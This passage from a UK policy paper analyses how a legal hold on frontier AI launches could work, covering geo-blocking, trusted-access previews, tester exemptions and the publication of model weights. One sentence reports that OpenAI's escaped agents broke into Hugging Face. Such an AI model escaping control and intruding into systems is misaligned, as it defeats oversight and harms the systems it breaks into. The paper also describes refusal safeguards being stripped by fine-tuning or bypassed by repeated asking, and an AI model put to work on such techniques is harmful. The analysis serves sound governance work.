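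That can be harsh under the AI Act, because the integrator must document the training and assess the risks of a model that it did not build and may be unable to inspect. The same rule would be much fairer under a standstill, because the integrator's only duty would be to stop offering the model, which it can always do.

The exclusion would need tightening because the guidelines do not specify whether a sentence in the terms of service is enough. A developer could write "not for use in the UK" and still answer requests it knew came from British customers. A UK version could let the developer rely on an exclusion only if it also tells its integrators about the hold, requires them to pass on the restriction, and cuts off any that ignore it.

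Binding both the developer and the integrator seems the best choice, provided that their duties differ. The developer would be liable for supplying UK users directly or through anybody else, subject to a defence that it took reasonable steps. An integrator would be liable only once it knew, or ought to have known, that the model was on hold. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 already divide responsibility in roughly this way. A producer may not supply an unsafe product, while a distributor may not supply one that it knows, or as a professional should have presumed, to be dangerous. A public register of held models would make it easy to judge what an integrator ought to have known, since the dentists' software company could look up a name. The company would still depend on its supplier to say truthfully which model that name referred to, so the statute should let it rely on a written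 answer.

### What makes a launch a UK launch

A developer in California can put a model online without considering the UK. A statute can define a UK launch by where the user is, which markets the supplier targets, or where the work takes place.

A test based on the user's location comes closest to covering the people the law is meant to protect, but "user" needs a definition. The Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media and search services, counts individuals as UK users if they are in the UK, and companies if they were formed under UK law. This includes an American tourist in London but not a British tourist in Spain. It also includes a bank formed in England whose software runs on a server in Dublin, which makes the definition useful for API customers. But on its own, a location test can make a developer liable for a user it has tried to keep out.

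A targeting test is fairer to suppliers because it depends on their own conduct, and British courts are used to applying it. In *Lifestyle Equities v Amazon* (2024), a trade mark case, the Supreme Court held that Amazon's American website had targeted British shoppers, partly because the site told them that it could deliver to the UK. For an AI developer, the equivalent signs would be a list of supported countries that includes the UK, prices in pounds or a British sales team. But a developer can remove all of these signs and still serve a hundred thousand people in Britain.

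Section 38 of ControlAI's draft bill requires a substantial part of the steps to occur in the UK. A person abroad can still commit the offence by directing, causing or materially influencing activities in the UK, and a court may consider who approved the funding, who could cancel the project and who allocated staff and computers. This location test suits the bill's main purpose, stopping people from building superintelligence, because a laboratory is in a particular place. It works poorly for a launch because it would probably exclude an American company that served Britain from Texas and cover a British data centre that served only Americans.

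Copilot shows how easily the place of activity can move. Microsoft has promised to process Claude requests from EU and EFTA customers inside Europe by the end of 2026 (Lamanna, 2026, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*). The promise does not extend to the UK, and Constantin reports that Anthropic processes the British data in the United States. If Microsoft later moved this processing to a data centre in Wales, the same product for the same customers could become a British activity under section 38, which would give companies a reason to keep their computers out of the UK.

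The Online Safety Act combines several tests. A service has "links with the United Kingdom" if any one of these is true:

- it has a significant number of UK users
- UK users are one of its target markets, or the only one
- people in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them

Parliament wrote these conditions for services already in operation, which owe continuing duties. A model that has not launched has no users, so it could never meet the first condition, and the third requires grounds that a review may not yet have produced. The drafter can fix the first problem by applying the test to the service through which the model will reach people. The big chatbots have had large numbers of British users for years, so a new model in one of them would qualify before anyone had used it. The statute would have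 to rely on targeting to cover a newcomer without an existing service.

"Significant number" has no set figure. This matters more for a hold than for content moderation, because a company can argue with Ofcom, the regulator under the Act, about its duties over several months, but a developer has to know on launch day whether the hold applies. A drafter could set a figure in regulations, or drop the phrase for any developer that already offers a service in the UK.

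The table applies the four tests to some awkward cases. The entries are interpretations of the tests' wording, since no court has applied any of them to a frontier model.

| Case | User's location | Supplier's targeting | Place of activity (ControlAI) | Online Safety Act links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chatbot with the UK on its list of supported countries | UK launch | UK launch | Probably not | UK launch |
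| Model on American servers inside office software sold to British firms | UK launch | UK launch by the integrator; arguable for the developer | Probably not | UK launch |
| Model in a British data centre that serves only Americans | No | No | Probably | No |
| British users who get round a developer's block | UK launch | No | Probably not | Only if they are numerous or the risk of harm is serious |

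A test that combines targeting and location would suit a standstill best. A company would count as launching in the UK if it offers the model to UK users, or if it continues serving them once it knows, or could easily find out, where they are. This covers ordinary public launches, integrators' products, and developers that remove prices in pounds from their websites but keep their British customers.

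### Geo-blocking and its leaks

To comply with a UK-only hold, a developer has to identify users in the UK and block their access, which is known as geo-blocking. Developers usually do this by IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. They use a commercial database to match each address to a country, and their servers refuse requests from blocked countries. They can also check the country of the user's payment card, the dialling code of their phone number or the national app store from which they downloaded the app.

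Each check can fail. A virtual private network, or VPN, passes a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so a person in Cardiff can appear to be in Amsterdam. Many people in Britain know how to use one, as VPN apps topped Apple's UK download chart in July 2025, when age checks under the Online Safety Act took effect. Multinational companies often send all their traffic through a single office abroad, which hides their British staff. The checks can also wrongly block a Belgian whose employer connects through London. People also resell accounts. American developers have refused to serve China for years, but users there still reach the models through VPNs and middlemen.

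Integrators are a larger loophole than VPNs, because one integrator may bring in more people than all the VPN users together. Requests made through an office suite reach the developer from the suite's own servers, so the developer can't use IP addresses to tell which users are in the UK. The integrator therefore has to do the blocking, which is another reason to bind both the developer and the integrator.

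A block that stops most ordinary customers may still be good enough, depending on what the hold is for. It is nearly sufficient if ministers fear that British hospitals and banks will come to depend on an unreliable model, since hospitals don't generally buy software through a VPN. It does very little if the fear is that a criminal will use the model to write malware, because the criminal can use a VPN or live in another country, and an attack from abroad damages a British hospital just as badly. A UK-only hold reduces that risk mainly by putting commercial pressure on the developer to fix the problem before it can sell in the UK.

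Strict liability for every leak would therefore punish developers for something that they can't prevent, in return for a small gain in safety. A duty to take reasonable steps is more realistic, and the statute or its guidance could list them:

- remove the UK from the published list of countries where the model is available
- refuse the model to accounts with a British billing address
- check IP addresses
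- notify integrators
- act on evidence of large-scale evasion

A regulator also needs a way to enforce the hold against a company with no office in Britain. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop working with a service, or internet providers and app stores to block access to it. These orders would work poorly against a single model, because the same app and web address usually serve older models too, and an internet provider can't block one without blocking them all.

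### How often developers have held models back from Britain

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has measured how often developers already launch models separately in the UK and the United States. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the UK and the EU with availability in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

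Smith said that 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11% in the EU, which is roughly 26 and 41 releases. The study counts 68 cases, about the sum of the two, so it seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places. Meta accounts for many of the cases, with about 15% of its releases delayed or withheld in the UK and 26% in the EU.

The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 cases, mainly data protection law and especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video were affected more than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet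 enforce them. Developers rarely publish their legal advice, so the researchers partly inferred the causes.

The headline percentage counts all releases equally, so a minor image tool matters as much as the best model in the world. Delays to the most capable models are more relevant to a frontier standstill. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web app for Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could use the model through the API from the same day as Americans.

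The Claude 3 Opus case shows drafters that a developer can separate a launch by country and by channel at once. Americans had the app and the API, while Europeans had only the API. A large developer would therefore need no new technical capability to comply with a UK hold that stopped the public app but let some API customers continue, or one that stopped both in Britain alone. However, developers chose all these separations themselves. The separations show that a company can launch in America without launching in Britain, but not how it would behave if a British authority controlled the date.

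### Whether a hold would cost Britain access

These figures give some support to Reynolds's worry that a testing law could lose Britain the newest models. Developers withheld products over data protection rules that didn't require permission to launch. A power to stop a launch is a stronger deterrent, and Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, who wants policymakers to consider delayed access when designing AI rules. On this reading, Britain's 7% figure reflects the effect of fairly mild law, and a standstill would increase it.

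In the same figures, Britain received 93% of releases on time, even though UK data protection law carries fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators clarified how the law applied or because the companies became more commercial. The researchers found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that was late or missing in either the UK or the EU. Smith's claim in October that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access relied on the eight-year average, so the 2026 finding weakens it. If legal uncertainty caused many of the late or missing releases, a hold with a clear trigger and a fixed end date might deter developers less than a vague law with no hold.

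The good result for early 2026 covers only public releases. In those months developers gave several of their strongest models only to selected organisations, so those models could not be counted as late public launches. GovAI also records that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which had been widely available, and the trusted-access version of Mythos. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. Britain could therefore lose access to a model even if it doesn't legislate.

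Both readings also tend to conflate late releases with missing ones. A hold delays access by design, so if a model arrives six weeks late because reviewers spent six weeks on it, the policy is working as intended. The loss to worry about is a model that never launches in Britain because its developer decides the country isn't worth the trouble. The study's headline figures combine late and missing releases, so they can't show how common missing releases have been.

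Even so, the evidence suggests that a general withdrawal from Britain is unlikely if reviews are short and predictable. It is much less informative about a long or open-ended hold. A developer that replaces its best model every few months would gain little from launching in Britain after a six-month review, since by then it would have a newer model to sell and another review to wait for.

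## Previews and access for trusted users

Several of the strongest models of 2026 reached selected companies weeks or months before the public, and some have never reached the public. Developers call these arrangements previews, limited releases or trusted access. If a standstill does not cover this stage, a developer could provide a model to hundreds of companies while it still counts as unreleased and a public body is reviewing it. But covering this stage would make banks and hospitals wait as long as the public for a model they could use to repair their defences.

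### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave hosted access to 11 partners, among them Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not plan to make the model generally available. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before the public heard of it.

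Partners could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They could connect through Anthropic's API or through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

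Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that they also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

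On 2 June, Anthropic expanded access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. This expansion was larger than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each new organisation had to meet security requirements first and that most provided critical infrastructure. A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, while the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners.

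On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. It regained permission to supply Mythos 5 to trusted American organisations at the end of June, and by mid-July it had started supplying some organisations abroad.

Very few British bodies had access in this period. AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability and, before launch, Fable's safeguards. None of the partners that Anthropic named in April is British. On 16 April Anthropic's UK head, Pip White, said that British financial institutions would get Mythos within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Weeks later they were still waiting. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said the matter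 had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration" (iTnews, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*). In July Harriet Rees, the Treasury's appointed adviser on AI in banking, said that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK operations of American lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*).

### How trusted-access programmes grow

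OpenAI began with looser entry rules. It started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a fine-tuned model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that the company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposes relying on identity checks, automated where possible. The company warned that it might limit use it could not see, such as use by customers whose data it does not keep.

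By August OpenAI had organised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak, and security companies were building its cyber models into their own products and services. On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, first to a select group in the tier for offensive-style work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems). The rest of the tier was due to get access over the following weeks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). In September Google had also given its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first.

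Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In June it wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a new three-tier scheme, with Mythos models available in every tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits each organisation to 25 users in the top tier, where Anthropic and the US government review applications together, and 75 in the middle tier. The lowest tier has no default limit, and an individual security researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply with a passport and perhaps a selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. In six months, access to models of this class had widened from about 50 chosen organisations to, in principle, anyone who does security work and can prove who they are.

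### Whether a hold should cover limited access

Developers permanently lose control of much of what trusted users get from a model. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about two months, and Anthropic says that checking and fixing them takes longer than finding them. An attacker could use a leaked description of a flaw until someone fixes it, even if the partner who found the flaw no longer has the model.

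Each new organisation also brings more employees with passwords and API keys that somebody might steal. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days and will require stronger protection against phishing from 15 December. A stolen trusted account is more dangerous than a stolen public one because it has weaker safeguards.

There is also a commercial reason to include previews in a hold. A developer whose largest customers are already paying for a model has less reason to hurry through a review. A standstill that exempted previews would also let the developer choose which companies get an advantage over their competitors until the review ended. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos.

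The main argument for an exemption is that defenders need a head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, each flaw that defenders repair this month leaves one fewer for attackers to find with a cheap model next year. A UK hold on previews would hurt some British organisations more than others. When an American company uses the model to repair Windows or Linux, British users get the repair too. But nobody will scan a British bank's own payment software unless the bank, or a contractor that can see its code, has the model.

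Small release stages also produce evidence that laboratory tests can't, such as which real requests the safeguards wrongly block. But this evidence is biased, because vetted security teams behave better than the general public. A preview without incidents is therefore a poor guide to what criminals would do with the same model.

Finally, the developer can withdraw hosted access. In the June episode, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, announced that the company was removing both models for all users.

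The case for an exemption is strongest when access is limited to a few dozen known organisations with good security, but the case for a hold grows stronger as a programme expands. It therefore makes sense to exempt small previews, provided the statute can define "small" in a way that developers can't easily stretch.

### Where to draw the line

A drafter who caps the number of users has to decide what to count, because fifty organisations could have a million employees between them. Anthropic's scheme counts people in its upper tiers, includes administrators in the total, and cuts off an organisation's access while it is over the limit. Even a count of people is a poor measure of the amount of use, because one person can run hundreds of AI agents at once. A developer could also divide its users among several programmes, each below the cap. The statute should therefore count everyone with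 access to the held model under any programme. It should count them worldwide, because a key stolen from a firm in Singapore can be used just as easily against Britain. Parliament could do this without regulating the Singapore firm, by making a cap on the worldwide total a condition of supplying UK users early.

Vetting confirms who a user is but doesn't show that the user is trustworthy. A passport check would exclude people with something to hide, but a developer that accepted everyone with a valid passport would in effect be launching the model publicly. The statute could require the developer to select named organisations and notify the reviewing body of them, which would rule out schemes that automatically admit anyone who meets published criteria.

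Purpose is harder to police because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A defender often has to write exploit code to prove that a flaw is real. An applicant can promise to scan only its own systems and then scan a rival's. The developer can detect this only if it keeps records of use, so an exemption based on purpose should require them. Resale can also defeat a purpose test. Anthropic lets approved security firms use the models to serve clients, but does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the models directly. Without a similar rule in the statute, one trusted partner could supply the model to thousands of its own customers.

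Payment is the weakest test of whether a model has been released. If only a sale counted as release, as Liam Byrne's remark about AI "sold" in Britain might suggest, Glasswing's members could have used Mythos Preview until their credits ran out, and the model would not have been released. A developer could also avoid the test by making the new model free to customers who pay for its older ones. But giving a private evaluator access would count as release if the evaluator paid for the computing time for its tests.

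A developer's ability to cut users off clearly distinguishes hosted access from published weights. But it doesn't distinguish a preview from a public launch, since Anthropic also cut off Fable 5, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer might also install a model on a customer's own machines and keep a contractual right to switch it off, but the customer could ignore that right. The statute should therefore require, as a minimum condition for a preview, that the developer be technically able to end access within hours.

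An exemption could combine the better parts of these tests: a worldwide cap on the number of organisations, a requirement that the developer name them to the reviewing body, records of use, a ban on resale, and a working cut-off. Where to set the cap is a matter of judgement. A limit of 200 organisations would have covered Glasswing in June. A limit in the thousands would have covered OpenAI's programme in April, but access that wide is barely a preview.

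### Why testers need their own exemption

AISI's latest cyber tests show the kind of access a reviewing body needs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards between 10 and 13 November, a week before the public launch. In all 12 attempts, the model broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, did so in all 11 attempts that finished.

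OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and AISI published its test findings on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. A ban on supply to any outsider would have prevented these tests, and a rule limiting testers to the public version could have spoiled them.

An exemption for AISI alone would be too narrow. SecureBio, a private evaluator of biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported early findings four days later. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a weakness in how an early version refused dangerous requests when a separate layer of filters was off. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, and SecureBio finished its work four days before the launch. A tester may need several versions of a model during one review, so the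 exemption should not expire when the first version is replaced.

The word "testing" is also ambiguous. AISI tests the model itself, while a penetration-testing firm uses the model to test somebody else's computers. An exemption for "testing" that did not distinguish between the two would cover much of Glasswing and Daybreak. California's SB 53 excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model, which at least specifies what is being tested. A UK exemption could both bar testers from using the model's output for other work and require them to report their findings to the reviewing body. A Glasswing partner that repaired its own software with Mythos would then count as a trusted user rather than a tester, however useful its feedback was to Anthropic.

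### The dispute over "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental". Developers and paying subscribers could use it at once, and Google opened it to free users within days. Google did not publish a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, until mid-April, and a fuller account followed at the end of that month. Google made the model "generally available" in June.

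In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking promises it made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Google and other companies had promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to be open about how outside bodies, including governments, were involved in testing. The letter concerned a model that the public could start using in March 2025. The signatories counted that as its release and held that Google owed its account of the testing by then.

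Google treated general availability, which follows an experimental launch, as the release. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in April that an experimental launch put a model out in a limited way to gather feedback, and that the model card would come with general availability. Doshi added that Google had already tested the model for safety. In reply to the letter, Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. A test in May 2025 would have come before release under Google's definition, but more than a month late under the parliamentarians' definition.

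The parliamentarians' reading is better for a standstill. If anyone who signs up can use a model, the developer has launched it publicly, even if the website calls it experimental, a beta or a research preview. Google fairly pointed out that an experimental product can be less finished than a full one, and the label helps customers know how much support and stability to expect. But the label has little to do with how many people can misuse the model.

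An exemption for previews should also not cover waiting lists when the developer has already promised the model to the public for the following week, because this is a staggered public launch. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it started with a limited set of organisations and announced that all paying ChatGPT users would follow "over the coming days".

### Whether each widening is a new release event

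If only the first outside use counts as a release, as in the EU, a preview can trigger the only review, leaving a later, wider release unreviewed. If every new user counts, Anthropic's June expansion alone would have produced about 150 release events, and a reviewing body would spend its time approving individual customers.

A set of fixed steps would avoid both problems. The developer would notify the reviewing body when it began a small preview, but would not have to wait. A release event would occur when the programme passed the cap, or when the developer let in anyone who met published criteria or opened the model to the public. Letting partners resell access should also count, because it can multiply the number of users without adding names to the developer's list. The table compares the three rules, assuming that those given access include UK users and that the cap is 100 organisations.

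| Change in 2026 | First outside use only | Every new user | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview (April) | Release event | Release events | Notice only |
| About 150 more join (June) | None | Release events | Release event |
| Public gets Fable 5 (June) | Only if Fable counts as a new model | Release events | Release event |
| Former users regain Mythos 5 after the US order | None | Arguable | None |
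| Individuals can apply for Mythos models (October) | Only for models not supplied before | Release events | Release event |

A review at a later step can be short if the model is unchanged, because the earlier results on what it can do still hold. Reviewers would concentrate on the new users, the safeguards and any misuse during the preview. But they should confirm that the model is unchanged, because a newer version may be more capable. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, in AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version.

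The statute must also specify what happens to existing users when a programme reaches the next step and a hold begins. The White House's objection in the spring delayed new members but let the roughly 50 existing members keep their access. The June order cut off everyone's access, including that of organisations partway through repairing their systems. A UK hold should normally work like the spring objection and freeze a preview at its existing size, with a separate recall power for when the preview itself has become dangerous.

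## Publishing a model's weights

A developer can freeze a preview or end it within hours, but it has no such control over weights that others have downloaded. Publishing weights should therefore be a separate restricted act, and the hold on it has to start before anyone outside the developer's control has a copy.

### What the developer gives up

Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's ability to monitor use, ban accounts or withdraw the model, all of which hosted access allows. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer can also no longer repair safeguards after somebody gets round them.

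Refusal training is part of the published weights, but users can train it away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments that did this. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a firm may remove them by accident. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task when AISI tested its hacking skills, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times, without retraining the model.

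Hosted models have a milder form of the same weakness. Researchers have stripped the protections from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service, but the provider can shut that service down.

Action after publication still has some effect. Repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so many people would have to rent it from a cloud company, which might refuse. AISI adds that safeguards help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse even if users can easily disable them. None of this stops a determined group that has its own copy and computers.

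The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists irreversible release separately from the lack of a power to halt deployment. It is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It expects the models' low cost to speed up adoption, which could embed foreign systems in the British economy. "Irreversible release" is a better category for a statute than "open-weight release" because it can include weights that reach the public through a partner or a thief.

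The prime minister's principles support the same conclusion. Burnham told MPs that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A developer can try to do that by controlling who gets an account on a hosted model, but not if anyone can download the weights.

### Acts that come before the first download

An order that arrives an hour after the upload may be too late, so the hold has to be automatic and cover the steps that lead to publication.

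Most open-weight developers use a public repository. They can upload the files privately and make them public later with one click, so a rule that covered only the click would give the authority no time to react. Private storage isn't perfectly safe either, because OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, the best-known model repository, in the summer. The statute could treat any upload to a public repository, even a private upload, as the restricted act unless the authority consents.

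A developer can release a model's weights by torrent without using a repository. It only has to post a short link, as the French company Mistral did with a new model in December 2023, and users' computers pass pieces of the file to one another. Once a few other people have the complete file, there is no central copy to remove. The restricted act should be offering the file or posting the link, whichever comes first.

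Giving weights to a cloud company that will run the model for customers is much less risky if the contract forbids the company to share them. This is a form of hosted access, so the rules for public launches and previews can cover it. But open-weight developers commonly send their weights to cloud companies shortly before publication, so that customers can use the model as soon as it is released. If the statute required developers to report these transfers, the reviewing body would learn of a planned publication in time to act.

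Sharing weights with partners is harder to classify. A partner whose licence allows republication can publish the weights without the developer, so handing over the file is the last step the developer controls. Weights may also leak despite a contractual ban on republication. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA as a torrent, about a week after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers. The phrase "foreseeably available", from New York's abandoned bill, would cover sharing weights with a partner who has permission to publish them, and arguably with a large group of researchers who don't.

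A developer could distribute an encrypted file in advance and publish the key later, as games companies do with large downloads. The definition should therefore cover both the weights file and the means of obtaining or using the weights. One workable rule would forbid a developer to give either to anyone who is free to pass it on, or whom the developer should expect to pass it on. Evaluators and cloud companies under a strict contract could still receive the weights.

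### How closely open models follow closed ones

AISI found that two open-weight models from 2026 performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. The stronger model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. AISI has less confidence in the comparison on long attacks because it is based on fewer tests.

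Other measurements give similar results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, found that open-weight models took up to 10 to 14 months to match the first AI systems at finding and confirming flaws, though they trailed by about eight months on benchmarks. The lag may be shorter in biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in August 2025.

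Open models may not catch up with the newest closed ones on the same schedule. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Open-weight models may be catching up partly through copying. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, even a hosted launch helps others publish similar weights sooner.

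People also adapt published weights quickly. Within months of gpt-oss's release, users had produced hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. Removing them sometimes takes only minutes, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of various models.

If the statute defines a frontier model by comparison with the best hosted model, an open-weight model that trails by six months may never qualify, although its release, unlike a hosted model's, cannot be reversed. Publication therefore needs its own threshold, perhaps set at fixed levels of ability in areas such as hacking and biology. The lag does help reviewers, because those who have already tested the closed models know roughly which abilities will appear in open ones next.

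### The case for leaving publication alone

Published weights are valuable partly because nobody can withdraw them. In June a US order cut off every foreign customer of Anthropic's two strongest models. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that MPs saw such restrictions as a sign of how risky it is to rely on allies for critical technology. A British laboratory that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever the US government decides. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone, and no provider can change or retire it halfway through a study.

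Researchers also need weights to study how a model works internally, which an API rarely allows. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on such access for some of its work. A long hold on publication would therefore slow some safety research.

Open models are also much cheaper. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), one developer estimates that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A hold that keeps such models out would mainly benefit a few large American companies. Baroness Stowell, who chaired a Lords inquiry into language models, made a similar point in 2024. In Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs*, she warns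 ministers not to let exaggerated predictions of an apocalypse, some from technology firms, lead to policies that "close down open-source AI development".

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically models the most serious security objection to withholding a model. Withholding delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency can steal weights, buy access through a middleman or use a rival's model, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software often can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, a restriction gives them an advantage.

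In the model, the probability that a group has found a substitute after *t* years of restriction is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds one. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years respectively. After three months, 21% of the attackers and 16% of the defenders would have a substitute, and after one year, 61% and 50% would. At these rates, a long restriction favours attackers considerably more than a short review does, but the rates are assumptions rather than measurements.

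Commey does not conclude that developers should always publish. Opportunistic criminals gain almost the full benefit of a public release because they wouldn't otherwise look for a substitute, and some losses would be permanent. Each of the four policies compared, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, comes out best under some assumptions. Under one policy, selected defenders get the model before it is published. They gain a real head start only if they finish their repairs before the publication date and before attackers find a substitute.

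The best-known official advice against restriction came in 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. NTIA's *Recommendations* found the evidence of added risk insufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. NTIA feared that a ban would prevent the government from gathering the evidence it lacked. It also thought restrictions could push investment and talent towards more permissive countries.

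NTIA's advice is more compatible with a short hold than its reputation suggests. The agency wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became widely available. It also told officials to monitor the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and in open ones, because restrictions work best before the ability reaches open models.

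That lead time now looks shorter. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's estimate this year, for hacking, is four to seven months. The models are also far more dangerous in skilled hands. But Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a British or American restriction would miss many of the important releases.

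US policy has not followed NTIA's approach. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by the chip company Nvidia and a start-up association. MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from tests that closed models have to pass.

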